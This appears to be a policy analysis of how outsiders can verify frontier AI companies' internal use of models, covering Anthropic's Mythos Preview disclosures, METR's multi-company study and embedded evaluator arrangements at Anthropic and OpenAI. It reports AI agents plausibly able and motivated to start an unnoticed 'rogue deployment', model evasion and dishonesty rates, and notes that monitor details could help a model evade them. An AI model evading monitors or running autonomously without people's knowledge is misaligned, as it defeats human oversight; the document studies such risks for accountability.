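Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a company's report without access to its models and systems. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record. But the record deters a company only if somebody can later discover that the statement was false. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers could check some claims about a model's behaviour, but not how the company uses the model.

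### Fifteen questions about Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a favourable test case for these questions because Anthropic published a long system card and a redacted risk update about it. The table shows how far Anthropic's public statements answer each question.

| Category | Question | What is public | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is it related to public models? | Comparisons with Opus 4.6; its exact relation to the later Fable 5 is unclear | Partly |
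| | How does it score on tests relevant to AI research? | Detailed results, including a 52-fold speedup of a training program | Yes |
| | What share of the computing spent on running models internally does it use? | No known figure | No |
| | How do its abilities differ from those of public models? | A large jump in hacking | Yes |
| Usage | What tasks does it do? | AI research, training other models, security and building safeguards | Yes, in outline |
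| | How long does it work without human steering? | People intervene less often than with earlier models; no times | Partly |
| | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | No known figure | No |
| Safeguards | What protections are in place? | Monitoring, and weights on separate machines; some details redacted | Partly |
| | How has the company tested them? | Testers attacked one key component of the monitoring system | Partly |
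| | How does it score on tests of alignment and monitoring? | Rates of evasion and dishonesty, and how often it suspected a test | Yes |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? | It could not manage access controls; no full list | Partly |
| | What rules and reporting channels do employees have? | Anonymous reporting of policy breaches; no detailed rules for using the model | Partly |
| | What behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? | Types of bad behaviour and some past responses; little about future ones | Partly |
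| | How does the company review its practices? | A 24-hour review, which it plans to repeat and rehearse earlier | Yes |
| | Who has access? | A small group for a day, then wide use; no number or seniority | Partly |

Anthropic's public documents contain answers to five of the questions, partial answers to eight and no answers to two. Both unanswered questions are about how much the company relies on its internal models. The documents would look much the same whether those models did a small part of Anthropic's research under close review or a large part with hardly any.

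Charnock and colleagues consider four of the questions especially important. Anthropic answered the one about differences from public models and partly answered those about protections and concerning behaviour. It left out the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company could provide this figure with little effort, but concede that it could reveal gaps in oversight and so might belong in private reports, which the public would not see.

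Even when a company confirms that it has used a model for a task, it can leave out how much the model did. Anthropic said that staff used Mythos Preview to train other models, but this could mean anything from fixing a few scripts to generating much of the training data.

### METR's study of four companies

In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also gave it non-public information, such as how they used the models. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, adds that METR could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

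METR looked at whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside a company. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. This finding is more informative than any one company's account of itself, because METR compared internal evidence from four competitors. But it covers the four companies together, so a legislator could not use it to tell which company most needed better controls.

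METR put its company-specific findings in private reports, and each company could approve which non-public evidence was published. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes the study as a pilot whose terms it helped negotiate. METR therefore needed the companies' agreement to begin the study and to publish its most detailed evidence.

The terms can be stricter when METR tests a single model. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account of METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which was much better evidence than an ordinary customer gets, but METR had less freedom to describe it.

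METR has nevertheless published unwelcome conclusions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey had too small a sample and was poorly framed. The review covered models up to Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's later survey of 18 people seems open to the same objection about sample size.

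### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use instead of testing it for a few days. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

In private, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

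On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes their access to internal tools as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. The team cannot see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. Anthropic also withholds the design of its models by default, but may share it if the stakes justify it.

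METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise.

The team is small for the task. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The team could examine a few important claims thoroughly, but would have to choose which ones.

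Using AI to read more documents helps only partly. METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on AI agents in their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack because there was so much material to read. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

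Better access also doesn't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to ensure that people can learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Embedded evaluators have some advantage because they can also examine what the model does in real work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

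OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

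- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If they do not, and OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo cannot publish it, but can say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

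METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities in doing so. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish some.

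| Arrangement | Can the outsider choose what to examine? | Can it publish without the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company study | Within negotiated terms | Not the non-public evidence |
| METR at Anthropic | Largely, apart from a few excluded categories | Yes, subject to limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Within four agreed claims | Partly; redactions and the rule on employees' statements apply |
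| METR at OpenAI | Yes, but only within one training run | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Among selected models and tests | Not results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none is tasked with checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones, so the team may never meet the person who is most worried.

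Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. All three later criticised the terms of the new assessments. They may resent their former employer, but announcements by OpenAI and Apollo confirm that access is limited.

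None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a model's training, internal use or release. Evaluators therefore have to persuade the company or the public, and restrictions on publishing make it harder to persuade the public.

A state has stronger powers. It can sue a company, and a court can order the company to hand over documents or change its conduct. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, as ITPro reported. But a lawsuit needs legal grounds, and this one came months after the attack.

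### Figures the companies publish themselves

The log-perplexity figures that Pachocki published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* help outsiders judge how fast OpenAI's models are improving, even without access to the company. Log-perplexity fell by about 16% between GPT-4 and the point where models began consistently solving open mathematics problems. Mowshowitz called the release of this data "an excellent sign".

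But OpenAI chose the test text, ran the measurements and decided when to publish them. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on an unreleased model or ask for results on a different text. An average result can also hide a rare but dangerous skill.

Anthropic's index of automated research tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does, which bears more directly on the two questions the company's documents left unanswered for Mythos Preview. The index is also Anthropic's own measure, so its value depends on how the company divides research into tasks and judges who did them. METR's criticism of the staff survey shows why an independent check would help. METR's team at Anthropic might have enough access to do one, but outsiders who see only the published index do not.

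Neither measure gives outsiders a right to future figures. A company could stop publishing just as its models began to improve unusually fast.

### Who pays and selects the evaluator?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies have given it access and tokens to run their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

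Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Faculty, which Accenture owns, might still do honest work, but a harsh report could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

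Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return, so payment is only part of the problem. METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they wrote and redacted their Hugging Face report. They also said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, Reuters reported. Their openness is reassuring, but it shows that evaluators face this pressure even when they aren't paid.

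Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two differ in who selects them, because a bank cannot replace its examiners with a firm it prefers. A regulator could likewise choose the evaluators for AI companies and charge the companies for them. Under the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, developers will still hire their own auditors.

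### What the remedies leave hidden

Charnock and colleagues would deal with most objections to disclosure through delay, redaction and confidential reporting. Each has a cost for the public.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the training that teaches a model to behave well and the safeguards that catch it when it misbehaves, to reduce the risk of theft and attack. A general description of the training seldom reveals a weakness, so a company can publish it. A precise description of the monitoring system might help an intruder, or the model itself, evade it, so they would send such details to trusted evaluators through secure channels. The public would learn that monitors exist but would have to rely on others to judge whether they work.

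To protect trade secrets, they suggest giving regulators information about a model's family first and publishing it after a short delay. Summaries could leave out details of how a company uses its computing power. This is reasonable for training methods, but Reuters notes that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk, so evaluators and companies will disagree about what to redact. Publishing the reason for each redaction would help readers see how much is missing, though they still wouldn't know what was removed.

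Delay also makes disclosures less useful. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a company's best model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long by the end of a 90-day reporting period. Charnock and colleagues partly address this by requiring an earlier report after any significant change, but they leave the definition of "significant" to future work.

They also worry that competitors would speed up if a company revealed that it was moving much more of its computing power to internal research. They propose that the company report this confidentially or in less detail. Regulators could then notice the start of an intelligence explosion, but voters might not hear of it until it was well under way. Kokotajlo would accept more openness because he expects rivals to race almost as hard anyway.

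Confidentiality is hardest to justify when it only protects a company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies may cooperate more fully with reviewers who agree to keep their findings private, and that fear of bad publicity could discourage companies from examining their own practices. Both risks are real, but a company could also use such an agreement to hide the fact that nobody reviews most of the changes its models make to their successors' training. Publishing the share of changes that go unreviewed would reveal neither the weights nor the training method.
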